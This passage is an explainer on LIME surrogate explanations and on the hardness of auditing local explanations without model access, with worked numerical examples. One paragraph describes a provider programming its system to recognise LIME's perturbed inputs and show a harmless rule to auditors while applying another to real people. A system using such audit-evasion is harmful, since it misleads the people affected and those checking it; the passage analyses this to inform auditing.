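A correct explanation can have a low R². For the linear model $2x_1 + x_2$, LIME identifies the right columns, but R² is only about 0.2 at the default kernel width because the surrogate uses only whether a value falls within the input's range, not where it falls inside or outside that range.

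With images, the surrogate can instead have a high R² while its explanation omits much of the original score. Suppose a classifier adds 0.6 to its score if one patch of sky is visible, and 0.3 if all ten patches of a ship are visible. The original image scores 0.9, and covering any one of the ship's patches lowers this to 0.6. But if LIME covers each patch with probability one half, the complete ship appears in only about one sample in 1,024. If all samples are weighted equally, the sky's coefficient approaches 0.6 as the number of samples grows, and each ship patch's coefficient approaches 0.0006. R² is 0.999 because the surrogate predicts nearly all the samples accurately, but the explanation leaves out the ship's contribution, which is a third of the original score.

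Comparing the surrogate's prediction for the unaltered input (0.60) with the model's (0.9) would reveal this problem. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest treating the difference between the two predictions as a hint about the explanation's reliability. It is only a hint, because they prove that the difference generally does not disappear even for linear models. For $2x_1 + x_2$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 8$, for example, the official package's surrogate would predict 12.5 with unlimited samples, but the correct value is 10.

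A high R² also doesn't rule out deception by the provider. A company could program its system to recognise LIME's altered copies and apply a harmless linear rule to them, while using a different rule for real applications. R² could then be close to 1 even though the surrogate describes a rule the company never applies to real people.

### Checking explanations without access to the model

People who receive explanations often can't query the model themselves. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask whether these recipients could check the explanations by pooling their information. For example, rejected job applicants could pool their application data, the company's decisions and the explanations they received.

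In the paper's framework, a local explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple classifier that is supposed to match the model within it. Three quantities matter:

- The *local loss* is the share of real cases in the region on which the simple classifier and the model disagree.
- The *explainability loss* is the share of all cases whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ, a threshold that the auditor chooses.
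- The *locality* λ is the smallest share of real cases that any explanation's region contains.

The auditor receives a random set of cases with their decisions and explanations, and has to estimate the explainability loss. One method is to split the cases into two halves and use the second half to test the explanations from the first. For each explanation, the auditor looks up the cases from the second half that fall inside its region and counts the disagreements. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of cases that suffices is

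$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}$$

where $\epsilon_1$ is the relative tolerance on the threshold and $\epsilon_2$ the tolerance on the estimated share. With a threshold of 0.2 and both tolerances at 0.1, this comes to about 50,000 cases if every region covers at least 5% of the population, and 2.5 billion if the smallest covers one person in a million.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, for small tolerances, every auditor needs a number of cases that grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. With fewer cases, any auditor's estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time for some model and set of explanations. If a region contains only a few of the collected cases, the auditor may be unable to tell whether its explanation is accurate. This is a worst-case result, so a particular company's model might be easier to check.

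Small regions are sometimes unavoidable. In the paper's example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, with the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation over a ball-shaped region either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data. This limit is about one data point in 20,000 for 10 dimensions and less than one in a billion for 20.

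LIME fits this framework only loosely, because its kernel's weights fall off gradually and don't mark a clear boundary around a region. If the region is the set of rows that share the input's quartile range in every column, then with ten independent columns it contains about one row in a million, and a pool of 10,000 applicants would usually include nobody else from it. The broad neighbourhood that LIME uses by default for tables contains most of the data and is easy to check, but a linear surrogate is less likely to match the model there. For images, almost none of LIME's half-covered copies resemble any real photograph, so collecting more photographs would hardly help.

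The bounds apply only to auditors who cannot query the model. An auditor with query access could generate new cases inside the region and compare the two classifiers directly. With about 2,400 queries, the auditor could estimate one explanation's local loss to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, however small the region is. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore see an independent auditor with more access to the model as the only way forward.

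They also stress that a low local loss is necessary but not sufficient for trust. Suppose a model rejects applicants by ethnicity, and ethnicity and postcode are perfectly correlated in the real data. An explanation that uses only postcode would match the model's decision for every real applicant and pass the audit.
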